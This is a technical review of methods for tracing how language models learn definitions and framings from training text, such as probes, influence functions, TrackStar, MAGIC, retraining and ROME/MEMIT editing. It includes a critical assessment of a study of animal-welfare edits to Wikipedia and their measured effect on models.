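To test whether a model stores "cultural Marxism" as a conspiracy theory, a researcher can train the conspiracy-theory probe without that term and then apply the probe to it. This is feasible in principle, since *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports that linear probes could recover attributes of real-world things from the activations for their names in all five models tested.

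The labels must not favor one side of the dispute. Many researchers take labels from Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database of structured facts, which may list only one answer where people disagree. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives the example of Cape Plaka in Crimea, which Wikidata lists under Ukraine. A probe trained on many such labels could reproduce Wikidata's choices, which a researcher might mistake for the model's.

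The probe might also label something a conspiracy theory only because the model associates it with that phrase. Even an article that denies that something is a conspiracy theory mentions the two together. To check for this, the researcher can add real events that people often discuss alongside conspiracy theories, such as MKUltra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. If the probe labels MKUltra a conspiracy theory, its result for "cultural Marxism" is weak evidence of how the model classifies that term.

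### Presence, use and origin

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is present in a model. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with the models' answers in OLMo 2, whose training data is public. For facts about things that appear only once in that data, probes scored 84%, but the models' multiple-choice answers were right 54% of the time. The gap narrowed in larger models, and the comparison may overstate it because a probe learns from labelled examples while the model answers without them. Still, a model could store Wikipedia's definition of a concept and give another one by default.

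A probe can also find a pattern that the model never uses, because the classifier can combine the activations in any way that predicts the labels, whether or not later layers do anything similar. To test whether the model uses the pattern, the researcher has to change the activations along the direction the probe found and see whether the model's answer changes. If the change makes the probe less likely to classify "cultural Marxism" as a conspiracy theory but the model defines the term exactly as before, the definition probably doesn't depend on that pattern.

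A model's activations don't show which training text an association came from. Many news reports could lead a model to associate "cultural Marxism" with conspiracy theories, just as a Wikipedia redirect could. Comparing two models trained on the same news, one with the redirect's target article and one without it, would show how much of the association comes from Wikipedia.

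## Tracing a model's answers back to its training text

The most direct way to test whether a document shaped a model's answer is to remove the document, retrain the model and compare the answers. Repeating this for each of the millions of documents in a corpus is impractical, so researchers use data attribution to estimate the result without retraining. For the answer "Cultural Marxism is a conspiracy theory", they would estimate how much less probable the answer would be if the model had never seen a given document, and repeat the estimate for every document in the training data.

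If a corpus contains ten copies of a Wikipedia article, removing one changes almost nothing, even if removing all ten would change the model's answer. A researcher tracing the article's influence therefore has to treat its copies as a group.

### The influence function

Most attribution methods start from the influence function, a tool from 1970s statistics that Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, derive it in this form:

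influence of z on q = ∇L(q) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| z | A training document |
| q | The query, which is the answer the researcher wants to trace |
| L | The loss on a text: minus its log-probability, so a lower loss means the model finds the text more likely |
| ∇L | The gradient: one number per weight, showing how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly |
| H | The Hessian: a square table showing how sharply the average training loss curves around the model's final weights |
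| H⁻¹ | The inverse of that table |
| · | Multiply two lists number by number and add up the results |

A positive score means that removing z would make the answer less likely.

The derivation starts from a fully trained model, whose weights minimize the average loss over n documents. If document z counts for slightly more in that average, the best weights shift a little, in the direction −H⁻¹∇L(z). Multiplying this shift by the query's gradient gives the change in the loss on the answer. Removing z is the same as lowering its weight in the average by 1/n, which raises the loss on the answer by about 1/n times the score. Researchers usually leave out the 1/n, which is the same for every document.

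To see why H matters, suppose a model has only two weights, the query's gradient is (2, 1), and the training loss curves ten times as sharply along the first weight as along the second.

| Document | Gradient | Score without H | Score with H |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 6 | 0.6 |
| B | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 |

With H in the formula, B's estimated influence is much larger than A's, even though A looks three times as influential from the gradients alone. The curve for the first weight is sharp, which means that the rest of the corpus strongly constrains that weight, so removing A would hardly change it.

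Real networks don't meet this formula's assumptions. Developers rarely train a model all the way to a minimum, and the loss may be flat or curve downwards in some directions, in which case H has no usable inverse. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the usual fixes change what the formula estimates. Retraining also involves chance, such as in the order of the documents, so even a perfect calculation would not always match the result of actually retraining the model.

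### Four ways to approximate it

H has a row and a column for every weight, so a model with 100 million weights would need a table of 10 quadrillion numbers. The simplest solution is gradient similarity, which leaves H out. The researcher compresses every gradient to save space, then checks how closely the direction of each document's gradient matches the query's. This takes little compute, but it repeats the mistake with document A.

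*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced TrackStar, which estimates H from how gradients vary together across many examples, including the queries themselves. Without the queries in that estimate, a set of questions that all end "is located in the following country" tends to retrieve passages that merely resemble that phrase. TrackStar also scales all gradients to the same magnitude, because long passages would otherwise dominate.

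For each layer separately, K-FAC replaces that layer's part of H with two much smaller tables, one based on the layer's inputs and the other on the gradients at its outputs. In theory, this comes closer to the true H than TrackStar does. EK-FAC refines K-FAC and needs one more pass over the data.

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) avoid using H. Training is a long chain of small updates, so they work backwards from the answer to the first update, adding up what each document contributed. They tested this on Gemma-2B by removing random 1% subsets of its instruction-tuning data and retraining it. Their predictions of how each removal would change the model had a correlation of 0.97 with the real results, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

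MAGIC takes a lot of computation. Tracing one answer through a training run of T steps takes T + T log T steps, according to *MathaMAGICal* (2026). However, *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that a single calculation predicts the effect of removing any group of documents, which would be useful for studying the effect of every copy of an article. The researcher must also be able to replay the training run exactly, so the method is better suited to a model trained for the experiment than to a finished commercial one. Removing a random 1% of the documents is probably an easier test than removing all the documents on one subject, because documents on the same subject may reinforce each other in ways that adding up their separate effects would miss.

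### Influence and support

A document that states a fact supports a model's answer, but it may not have led the model to give that answer. Chang and colleagues measured support and influence separately. They trained models with 154 million, one billion and eight billion parameters on two passes through C4, which came to 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. They then traced 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located.

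To measure support, they checked whether any of the ten top-ranked passages stated the fact. To measure influence, they took the finished model, trained it for one more step on a single passage and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer. They compared TrackStar with BM25, a keyword search that ranks passages by the words they share with the query and counts rare words for more. These are the results for the largest model:

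| Texts searched | Chosen by | Facts with a supporting text in the top ten | Average change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts | BM25 | 77% | +0.41% |
| The same | TrackStar | 50% | +0.90% |
| The same | Known to state the fact | – | +0.52% |
| All of C4 | BM25 | 85% | +0.83% |
| All of C4 | TrackStar | 52% | +2.11% |

The keyword search was better at finding sentences that state a fact, but the passages TrackStar retrieved had a larger effect on the model, larger even than that of sentences known to state the fact. Finding Wikipedia's definition in a corpus therefore doesn't show that it caused a matching answer. The influence measure somewhat favours TrackStar, because it uses one training step, which moves the weights along the passage's gradient, and TrackStar selects passages by comparing gradients. It also measures the effect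 a passage would have at the end of training, when the model may already have learned the fact.

Many of the influential passages helped the model guess. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a political scientist in California. Another top passage gave a man's birthplace as Amsterdam, which would help a model guess that he spoke Dutch. For facts whose two names appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages of C4, nearly 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact, and about as many matched at least part of one of the names. Some passages were irrelevant.

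Support and influence aligned more closely as the models grew and trained for longer. They may align even more closely in today's models, many of which have far more than eight billion parameters.

Chang and colleagues also traced 1,592 answers that they had marked wrong. For 28.5% of them, TrackStar retrieved at least one passage that supported the model's answer, often because the question was ambiguous. For example, the expected country for "Victoria Park" was Australia, but the model chose the United Kingdom, and the top passage described the park in London. Researchers could use attribution in the same way to find which texts lead a model to put one sense of a contested term first.

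### How often Wikipedia appears among influential documents

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, broke down influential documents by source. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and gave each 40 factual questions. Scoring a whole corpus for one question takes about as much computation as pretraining, so they applied EK-FAC to a sample of five million documents.

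The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's questions and 30% of the larger one's. The larger model's questions were more obscure, so this doesn't contradict Chang and colleagues' finding about size. For a question about the world's tallest mountain, the most influential document was a list of trivia questions. The answer also appeared in a Portuguese news report, so a researcher who searches only English text could miss some supporting documents.

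Wikipedia was about five times as common in the smaller model's top 50 documents as in its training data, and six times as common in the larger model's. A collection of maths and trivia was 27 times as common for the smaller model and 16 times for the larger. On these figures alone, Wikipedia seems to have several times the influence its size would predict.

But Wikipedia was almost as over-represented at the bottom of the ranking, among the documents that made the models' answers less likely. The simplest explanation is that Wikipedia has a lot of text about the subjects of factual questions, so its pages are more likely than most to affect an answer in either direction. The fivefold figure therefore doesn't measure how much more weight a model gives a Wikipedia passage than another passage that says the same thing. To estimate that, a researcher would have to compare the influence of matched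 passages from Wikipedia and elsewhere. Also, the questions were about settled facts rather than contested definitions.

### Retraining without the supporting sentences

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether attribution methods find the text from which a model learned a chosen feature. They trained one model on the full text and another, from the same starting weights, on the text without the sentences that contained the feature. If only the first model learned the feature, it probably did so from the removed sentences, and a good attribution method should rank them highly.

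They began with grammar, using models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. For example, a model should assign a higher probability to "The boy hurt himself" than to "The boy hurt herself". Removing sentences with reflexive pronouns such as "himself" from the training text cut the largest model's accuracy from 75.0% to 49.9%, no better than guessing.

To test factual knowledge, Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model with about 356 million parameters on one pass through English Wikipedia (4.8 billion tokens). They drew the test from BEAR, a set of 7,731 facts that each link two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. They kept the 3,221 facts whose entities appeared together in at least ten sentences, so that the model had a fair chance to learn them. For each fact, the model had to pick the right answer from a list of up to 60 in three different phrasings, and the fact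 counted as learned only if all three answers were right.

For each fact the first model had learned, the researchers removed every sentence they could find that named both entities in the fact, including by an alias or an adjective such as "Polish". They also removed sentences that named only one of the two, unless that entity had 30,000 or more mentions. In all, they removed 2.3 million sentences, or 1.2% of the corpus.

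Accuracy fell from 20.5% to 17.3%, a drop of only 3.2 percentage points. The totals behind those percentages show much more movement:

| | Second model right | Second model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model right | 398 | 261 | 659 |
| First model wrong | 158 | 2,404 | 2,562 |

The second model lost 40% of the facts that the first had learned but gained 158 others. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing text about one fact can help with another. For example, a model trained on less text about Warsaw is less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic. Chance must also account for some of the changes in both directions, since the researchers trained each model only once and shuffled its data independently. A third model trained on the full corpus would have shown how much of the change was due to chance.

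The other 60% of the learned facts survived. The filter probably missed some wordings, and it kept sentences that mentioned only a very common entity such as France. A model can also guess well from related facts or by choosing the most common answer.

Sindlinger and colleagues then ran the attribution methods on the 261 lost facts, searching five million sentences plus the ones they had removed for each fact. TrackStar did best, with 26% of its top ten sentences naming both entities. That is far above chance, because such sentences were a tiny fraction of the candidates, but about three-quarters of its top results still didn't contain the fact.

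With K-FAC, 19% of the top-ten texts named both entities and 66% named only one, such as a sentence about Paris that never mentions France. In a second, overlapping classification, 22% were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to gradient scaling, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. Fewer texts described the same relation with a different answer, such as the capital of Germany when the question was about France.

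K-FAC did better on some of the grammar. Up to 86% of its top ten sentences contained the right pattern for sentences like "There are few cars", though only 30% did for reflexive pronouns. Many of the sentences without the right pattern were still relevant, as "The boy hurt his knee" might be to "The boy hurt himself".

Such indirect evidence can affect a model's accuracy. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) tested 15 points of grammar by removing influential training sentences that did not contain the pattern being tested, then retraining the models. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, this lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences. The retraining took about 5,700 hours of graphics processor time, even though the models trained on no more than about 100 million tokens.

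All of these models are very small by current standards, and larger ones may rely more on sentences that state a fact outright. Even so, Sindlinger and colleagues' results suggest that an answer may have depended partly on a text even if the model still gives it after that text is removed, and that a highly ranked text may not contain the answer.

### Why a framing is harder to trace

Researchers can find sentences about a person's birthplace by searching for the names of the person and the place, but a framing can be expressed without any fixed set of words. A newspaper can treat cultural Marxism as a conspiracy theory by writing "so-called" before it, putting it in quotation marks or quoting only its critics. Researchers can't list every such sentence, so it is hard to build a corpus that lacks the framing or to check which documents a model learned it from. Since most of the facts persisted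 after their supporting sentences were removed, a framing found across hundreds of websites would probably persist after one Wikipedia article was removed, even if that article had helped to establish it. The same problem arises with small edits scattered across many articles, such as edits about animal welfare.

Attribution methods also do worse when many texts convey the same thing. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B further training on invented facts, so they knew which documents the model had learned each fact from. When each fact had one document, the attribution method EK-FAC ranked the right document first 70% of the time. When each fact had 50 differently worded documents, EK-FAC ranked only 45% of those documents in the top 50. The corresponding figures for TRAK, an older method, were about 90% and under 10%.

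Yu and colleagues found that the useful evidence sits in a few words, while the usual methods average over the whole document. They also found that the standard loss hides words the model already knows well:

gradient of the standard loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the log-odds loss

Here p is the probability the model gives to the word, and the log-odds loss is −log(p / (1 − p)). If p is 0.99, the standard gradient for that word is a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. A definition that a model has seen many times could therefore get a low influence score because the model learned it so well. The opening sentences of Wikipedia articles are obvious candidates for this because so many sites copy them.

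Switching to the log-odds loss and counting only the highest-scoring words in each document raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. But the facts Yu and colleagues used were artificial, such as an invented function that always returns the same value, and depended on a few distinctive words. These changes may help with a phrase like "conspiracy theory", but should help less when the framing comes from an article's choice of which critics to quote.

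Toxicity is a diffuse property that researchers have tried to trace to training text. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Coalson and colleagues on a small model, Pythia-160M. Dropping the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxicity reduced it by no more than 10%. Dropping half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model's perplexity 21% worse. Coalson and colleagues cut toxicity by a factor of four to ten when they instead penalised selected short stretches of text during training, about 2% of all tokens. A study of framing should therefore probably score sentences or phrases rather than whole articles.

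### Comparing two rival wordings

Many documents get a high influence score simply because they are on the right subject. To remove much of this effect, a researcher can write two sentences that differ only in the disputed words and subtract one score from the other:

contrast for z = influence of z on wording A − influence of z on wording B

Suppose wording A is "Cultural Marxism is a conspiracy theory" and wording B is "Cultural Marxism is a school of thought". The scores below are invented.

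| Training document | Influence on A | Influence on B | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article on the Frankfurt School | 0.30 | 0.34 | −0.04 |
| List of books on Marxism | 0.28 | 0.27 | +0.01 |
| News report on the conspiracy theory | 0.24 | 0.08 | +0.16 |

The Frankfurt School article would rank first on its score for wording A alone, although it slightly favours the rival definition. Ranking by the contrast between the two definitions puts the news report first.

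Sindlinger and colleagues used this contrast in their own rankings, where it was essential for two of the four points of grammar but made little difference for facts. Few texts support a false statement such as "Paris is in Germany", so subtracting its score removes little. Each rival framing has its own body of text, so a contrast should help more with framings than with facts, though none of these studies tested that. The two wordings should be about equally long, and the researcher should repeat the comparison with several paraphrases.

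A researcher can also trace a concept instead of a sentence. *Concept Influence* (2026) measures a document's influence on a concept, and Sindlinger and colleagues report that this finds the relevant texts more directly than the usual method of measuring influence on the loss, which tends to pick out texts generally related to the query. For cultural Marxism, a researcher could train a probe to recognise conspiracy theories and trace the probe's score, which would cover many wordings at once.

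Wikipedia's editors usually replace a definition instead of deleting it, and Matlin and colleagues stress that an estimate for removing a document doesn't carry over to replacing it. The influence function gives a rough estimate for a replacement if the researcher scores both versions of the article:

change in favour of wording A ≈ (contrast for the new version − contrast for the old version) / n

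This requires leaving the gradients at their original lengths, because scaling them to the same length discards the size of the effect. For several copies, the researcher would add up the estimates, but Matlin and colleagues warn that the sum can differ from the effect of changing the whole group. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), which compares deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same influential examples, also notes that influence estimates can predict the effects of such changes poorly.

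Attribution is therefore most useful for deciding which retraining experiments to run. If Wikipedia's copies and a set of news reports both have a high contrast, the researcher can train one small model with the old Wikipedia wording restored, another without the news reports, and a third on the unchanged corpus. Repeating each run with the training data shuffled differently would show whether the models differ by more than chance.

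## A test case of 125 animal-welfare edits to Wikipedia

In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) used attribution and retraining to study 125 edits by the Pro-Animal Wikipedians (PAW), volunteers who add sourced material on animal welfare to Wikipedia articles. Their study is the most direct test of whether organised editing changes language models. They conclude that it does, and that PAW's edits have already affected the models most people use. Their experiments support only the narrower claim that a model trained on the edits gets better at predicting text on the same topic.

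All three tests come from people with a stake in the results. Brazilek co-founded Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) and leads its technical work. According to CaML's *Who We Are*, the group wants future AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings. Gnauck belongs to PAW. They disclose these ties and say the edits survived Wikipedia's normal review. No outside group appears to have repeated the study.

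### The edits and the questions

The 125 edits cover 115 articles. *Advocates can influence LLM values by editing Wikipedia*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, lists McDonald's, the American politician Dianne Feinstein and the African Development Bank among the subjects. A typical edit adds a section on a company's promise to stop using eggs from caged hens, or on criticism of its slow progress. Such edits bear on due weight because they give animal welfare more space in an article about something else. They don't change the article's title or definition.

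For one test, Brazilek and colleagues paired each welfare section with a section of the same article that covered another subject, such as the company's history or store locations. Only 31 articles had suitable sections of both kinds, which gave 36 pairs, or 72 sections. For the other two tests, they used every edit that had usable text (118 sections from 108 articles) and added 118 random passages from WikiText-103, a ready-made collection of Wikipedia text.

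They also wrote 80 questions about animal welfare, such as "What is Aldi's animal welfare policy?", and 90 general ones about the same companies and people, such as "How many stores does Aldi have?" If the edits affect only what a model has learned about animal welfare, they should matter only for the welfare questions.

### Ranking the matched sections

TrackStar, which compares the gradients of documents and queries, used Llama 3.1 8B to rank the 72 sections for each question. Half of the sections were about welfare, so they would fill about half of the top places if the ranking were random.

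| Places counted | Welfare sections' share, welfare questions | Welfare sections' share, general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 68.0% | 51.7% |
| Top 10 | 66.6% | 49.4% |
| Top 15 | 63.7% | 48.3% |

For welfare questions, an average of 3.4 of the top five sections were about welfare, compared with 2.5 expected by chance. This difference is statistically reliable but modest. The other sections covered topics such as store locations. A keyword search would have been a useful comparison. It might have done better, as it did when Chang and colleagues looked for passages that state a fact.

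The welfare and control sections tied on the general questions, even though many of those questions ask about store numbers, revenue or history, which the control sections cover. A method that matches questions to relevant text should have put the control sections well ahead. Either TrackStar was poor at matching these questions to sections, or the welfare sections had some advantage unrelated to their topic that made up the difference.

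The test also can't show that Llama learned anything from the edits. TrackStar can score a text that a model has never seen, and here it ranked only 72 sections, so some of them had to rank highest. Llama 3.1 8B best fits the May 2019 version of Wikipedia, and it may have trained mostly on versions of these articles that lacked PAW's sections.

### Fine-tuning on the edits

For the MAGIC test, which works backwards through a training run, Brazilek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on all 236 passages five times for each set of questions, using a different random seed and therefore a different passage order each time. In every run, the ten most influential passages for the welfare questions were all PAW edits. For the general questions, four to six of the top ten were PAW edits, about as many as expected by chance. The average gap in influence between edits and controls was 6 to 30 times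 as large for welfare questions as for general ones. When they checked MAGIC's predictions by leaving out subsets of the passages, the predicted and actual effects ranked in exactly the same order.

That check shows that MAGIC was accurate for this small training run. But the outcome was almost inevitable, because a passage about caged hens will help a model predict a question about animal welfare more than a passage on a random subject. Brazilek and colleagues deliberately chose unrelated controls because they thought older versions of the same articles would blur the contrast by sharing names and some subject matter with the edits. Yet a model would train on the older version if PAW had never edited the article, so measuring an edit's effect requires comparing it with that version.

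The queries are also a problem, because the examples in the study's appendix are bare questions or phrases with no answers attached. MAGIC therefore seems to have measured how well the model predicted the wording of the question. A passage could score highly by making the words "animal welfare" more likely after a supermarket's name, regardless of how the model would then answer. Brazilek and colleagues accept part of this criticism, listing as a limitation that they measured prediction and not what a chatbot says in conversation.

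In the last test, they fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the 118 edits and another on the 118 controls, then measured perplexity on both sets of text.

| Model | Perplexity on welfare text | Perplexity on control text |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the edits | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Fine-tuned on the controls | 12.4 | 11.4 |

The headline 32% improvement on welfare text comes from comparing the two fine-tuned models. The improvement over the untouched model is 29%. Training on random Wikipedia passages improved the prediction of those passages by 26%, so little of this effect is specific to PAW's edits.

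In their abstract, Brazilek and colleagues call the welfare text "held-out", which would mean that the model had not trained on it. But in their methods section, they say they trained on all 118 sections of each kind and then scored "both text sets", and they don't mention setting any sections aside. The 8.4 is therefore probably a score on the training text, and some of the drop may come from the model memorizing those sections.

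A large drop in perplexity need not change a model's answers much. In *How2Everything* (2026), researchers trained Olmo 3 7B on a further 10 billion tokens, in which chosen web pages appeared between zero and ten times. Ten appearances cut perplexity on those pages from 10.4 to 1.4, but the model's score for writing the instructions they contained rose only from 14.0 to 16.5. The score was highest, at 17.3, after one appearance. A model may pick up a company's egg policy more easily, because writing good instructions takes more than recall, but the result suggests that perplexity is not a reliable measure of behaviour.

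### Topic and framing

A model that trains on a section about a supermarket's caged hens might learn only that the subject comes up in connection with that supermarket, or it might also learn to describe the cages as cruelty rather than as a purchasing decision. None of the three tests can distinguish between these outcomes, because none of the controls were about animal welfare. Brazilek and colleagues suggest fixing this by comparing PAW's sections with welfare text by other writers.

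Brazilek's second study, *Assert, don't describe* (Brazilek and Dunn, 2026), used pairs of short passages on the same animal-welfare topic that differed in one feature, such as moral vocabulary or hedging. MAGIC was unreliable when the topic was held constant. Its estimated effects shrank towards zero as the number of pairs grew from 100 to 1,000, and the largest ones changed sign between versions of the dataset. Brazilek and Dunn attribute its earlier success to the contrast between whole topics. Perplexity was no more reliable. Moral vocabulary and hedging at first seemed to matter, but the differences almost vanished once both passages in a pair contained the same animal-welfare words. Brazilek and Dunn conclude that the model had been learning vocabulary rather than a stance.

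They then measured stance with 50 pairs of prewritten answers that shared most of their vocabulary but reached different conclusions. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 1B gave the pro-welfare answer the higher probability in 48 of the 50 pairs. Training on passages with moral vocabulary left the model more pro-welfare than training on the same scenes without it, and hedged passages had the opposite effect. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern, though several of the effects were weaker. Most of the fine-tuned Llama models ended up less pro-welfare than the original model, even though all of them had trained on text about animals.

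So more text on animal welfare doesn't by itself make a model more sympathetic to animals. Moral language seems to help, but Wikipedia's neutrality policy keeps most of it out of articles. If PAW's edits follow that policy, as its members say, they may well teach models about animal welfare but do little to make them more sympathetic to animals.

The edits might still change a conceptual default if they led a model to mention animal welfare when someone simply asked about a company. The general questions are the most relevant here, and the edits had almost no influence on them. Brazilek and colleagues present this as proof that the effect is specific. It could equally mean that the edits don't change what a model says unless the user brings up animal welfare first. The test scored only the wording of questions, so it is weak evidence either way.

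Public replies to the study mostly concern Wikipedia's rules. On LessWrong, one commenter objected that Wikipedia should not be a propaganda tool, and another warned that Wikipedia bans recruiting people to sway its decisions. Defenders answered that PAW cites reliable sources, and that the ban covers recruiting allies for a dispute, not inviting people to join a project.

### How much the effect shrinks in a large model

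Brazilek and colleagues argue that their results carry over to frontier models, the most capable ones, with only a two- to fivefold loss. They start from this calculation:

dilution = 15 trillion / (w × e × 1 trillion) = 15 / (3 × 3) ≈ 1.7

A frontier model trains on 15 trillion tokens, and their figure for the small Llama model is 1 trillion. Here w is the extra weight that developers give Wikipedia, and e is the number of passes. The two may partly overlap, since the extra weight in the Pile consisted of three passes.

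The larger problem is the starting point. The effects they measured didn't come from the small model's pretraining. They came from fine-tuning, in which the edits were half of the passages in the MAGIC test and all of them in one arm of the perplexity test. A fair comparison sets that share against the edits' share of a frontier model's training:

dilution = share in the experiment / share in frontier training

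The table sets the MAGIC test's share at one half, which assumes that edits and controls were equally long on average. It keeps the figure of 15 trillion tokens, which Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) also give for Llama 3 in *Hubble*. Brazilek and colleagues don't report the length of the sections, so the table uses two guesses. The figure of nine exposures is their own value for w × e. The last row multiplies it by a hundred, on the assumption that the web also holds enough copies and paraphrases to justify that.

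| Tokens per section | Exposures to each section | Edits' share of training | Dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1 in 636 million | 318 million |
| 200 | 9 | 1 in 71 million | 35 million |
| 500 | 9 | 1 in 28 million | 14 million |
| 500 | 900 | 1 in 282,000 | 141,000 |

None of these is anywhere near five. For the perplexity test, each figure in the last column would double.

The calculation removes the grounds for "two to five", but it doesn't show that the effect is 14 million times smaller. A text's influence may not be proportional to its share of the training data, and nine exposures might supply most of a model's information about a subject as obscure as one supermarket's hens.

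Wei and colleagues provide better evidence because they inserted passages into the pretraining data of models with one billion and eight billion parameters. They chose at random which passages to insert and how often, up to 256 times. The same number of copies had a weaker effect in a run of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. In the shorter run, four copies of a Wikipedia passage, or one per 25 billion tokens, measurably changed the larger model's predictions of it. If relative frequency were all that mattered, a run of 15 trillion tokens would need 600 copies for the same effect. Larger models learn from fewer copies, so a frontier model may need far fewer than 600, but nobody has shown that nine would be enough.

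The effect of passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end. Passages that appeared only in the last quarter had a stronger effect on the model than those spread over the whole run. PAW's edits would therefore have more effect on a model whose developer saves Wikipedia for the final stage of training.

Apart from repeated passes, Brazilek and colleagues' main reply to the dilution worry is that news reports, trade publications and campaign groups describe the same promises and criticisms as the edits. Wei and colleagues' results give this some support, since their larger model answered questions from a person's name alone more accurately after training on many paraphrases of a biography than on many exact copies. But this reply also weakens the case for the edits, because the same reports could teach a model to link a supermarket to caged hens even if PAW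 had never edited the article.

They also argue that because PAW's sections are in articles about famous companies, a model will associate animal welfare with names that appear constantly in its training data. This is plausible, and testing it would require asking a model about the companies without mentioning animals.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

The deciding experiment would pretrain models on a corpus with known contents and change nothing except the edits. Each article would appear in one of four versions, assigned at random:

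| Version of the article | Purpose |
|---|---|
| As it stood before the edit | Baseline |
| With a new section of equal length on another subject | Shows what any added text does |
| With PAW's section | Shows the full effect of the edit |
| With the same facts in a rival framing | Separates framing from topic |

The researchers would first remove other copies of the articles from the corpus, as Wei and colleagues did with their inserted passages. They would then train four models, rotating the versions so that every article appears in every version once. They would repeat the set at 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, with one to several hundred exposures, to measure how fast the effect shrinks. They would also train a set without the matching news reports to test the argument about corroboration. If the edits change answers only when the reports are missing, Wikipedia adds little to what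 the press supplies.

Each model should then go through post-training before being tested. Brazilek and Dunn cite *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), which found that training a model to be helpful weakened the compassion for animals it had gained from earlier training. With search turned off, the researchers would ask each model to describe each company, without mentioning animals. Readers who don't know which version the model saw would record whether welfare comes up, how early, and in what terms.

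PAW's 115 articles might be too few to detect the edits' effect. If models mention welfare for 10% of companies without the edit and 20% with it, the researchers would need about 200 articles per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between separate groups. Rotating the versions lowers that number because each article is then compared with itself.

A trial that starts from a finished base model would need less compute. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a suitable design, in which Qwen3-14B Base trained on 13.6 million tokens of synthetic animal-welfare documents and an equal amount of ordinary web text. A control model trained on the same total amount of text, all of it ordinary, and the recipe includes instruction tuning afterwards. PAW's sections could replace the synthetic documents, although at 500 tokens each they contain only about 59,000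 tokens. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports using much more text to instil concern for animals, with 2,200 training documents of up to 2,500 tokens each. The trial would be most informative if it found no effect, because edits that don't change a model's answers when concentrated late in training are unlikely to do so as one part in 28 million of its pretraining.

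## Changing a definition to see what else changes

Pretraining several models to study one set of edits takes a lot of compute. It takes less to change how an already trained model defines one concept and check whether its other answers change to match. A model might give a new definition of "protest" but still classify strikes and marches by the old one. If so, rewording a Wikipedia lead could change a model's answer to "What is X?" but little else.

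### Four ways to change a definition

In *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) compared three knowledge-editing methods, which change a trained model's weights, with a simple prompt. In one test, they tried to make a model define "military person" as "someone who rides horses in horse racing or steeplechase racing", which is the definition of a jockey.

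Prompting does not change the model's weights. The researcher puts the new definition at the top of the prompt, much as a search tool would supply a page, and then asks the question.

Fine-tuning is further training on a small amount of text. The researcher gives the model the words "The definition of military person is", measures the probability the model assigns to the new definition, and adjusts the weights to raise that probability. The researcher repeats these steps until the model predicts the definition well. Wang and colleagues adjusted the weights in only one layer.

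ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which dates from 2022, calculates the change directly. As Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, such methods treat part of a layer as a lookup table. A matrix of weights, W, turns a key k (numbers that represent the subject) into a value v (numbers that carry what the model has stored about it):

Wk = v

The edit then takes four steps:

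1. Find the layer. The researcher adds random noise to the concept's name, so that the model loses the right answer, then restores the original activations one place at a time to see where the answer comes back.
2. Record k, the numbers that enter the matrix at the last token of "military person".
3. Search for a new value, v*, that makes the model produce the jockey definition.
4. Change W so that k now yields v*.

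The simplest change that does this is:

new W = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k)

Here kᵀ is k written as a row. The edit also shifts the value for every other key k′ that resembles k, by (k · k′) / (k · k) of the full change. If k is (1, 0), the value for a key of (0, 1) stays the same, but the value for a key of (0.6, 0.8) shifts by 60% of the full change. ROME's actual formula uses statistics about typical keys to reduce this spillover.

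MEMIT, from 2023, works in the same way but spreads the change over several layers.

### Reciting and sorting

Wang and colleagues built a test set called ConceptEdit, with 452 concepts and 8,767 instances of them, such as Victoria University Press for "publisher". They took the concepts and instances from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and most of the definitions from Wikidata. They edited the model to replace each concept's definition with that of another concept, from the same broad category in one test and from a different category in another. They edited one concept at a time and restored the original model before the next edit.

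These are the results for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat when both concepts came from the same category. The last column shows the net share of instances that the model stopped placing under the edited concept.

| Method | Tokens of the new definition predicted correctly | The same, with reworded prompts | Unrelated definitions left unchanged | Instances reclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 89.6% | 84.5% | 0.7% |
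| ROME | 92.5% | 70.9% | 92.8% | 32.7% |
| MEMIT | 91.2% | 78.5% | 89.9% | 30.8% |
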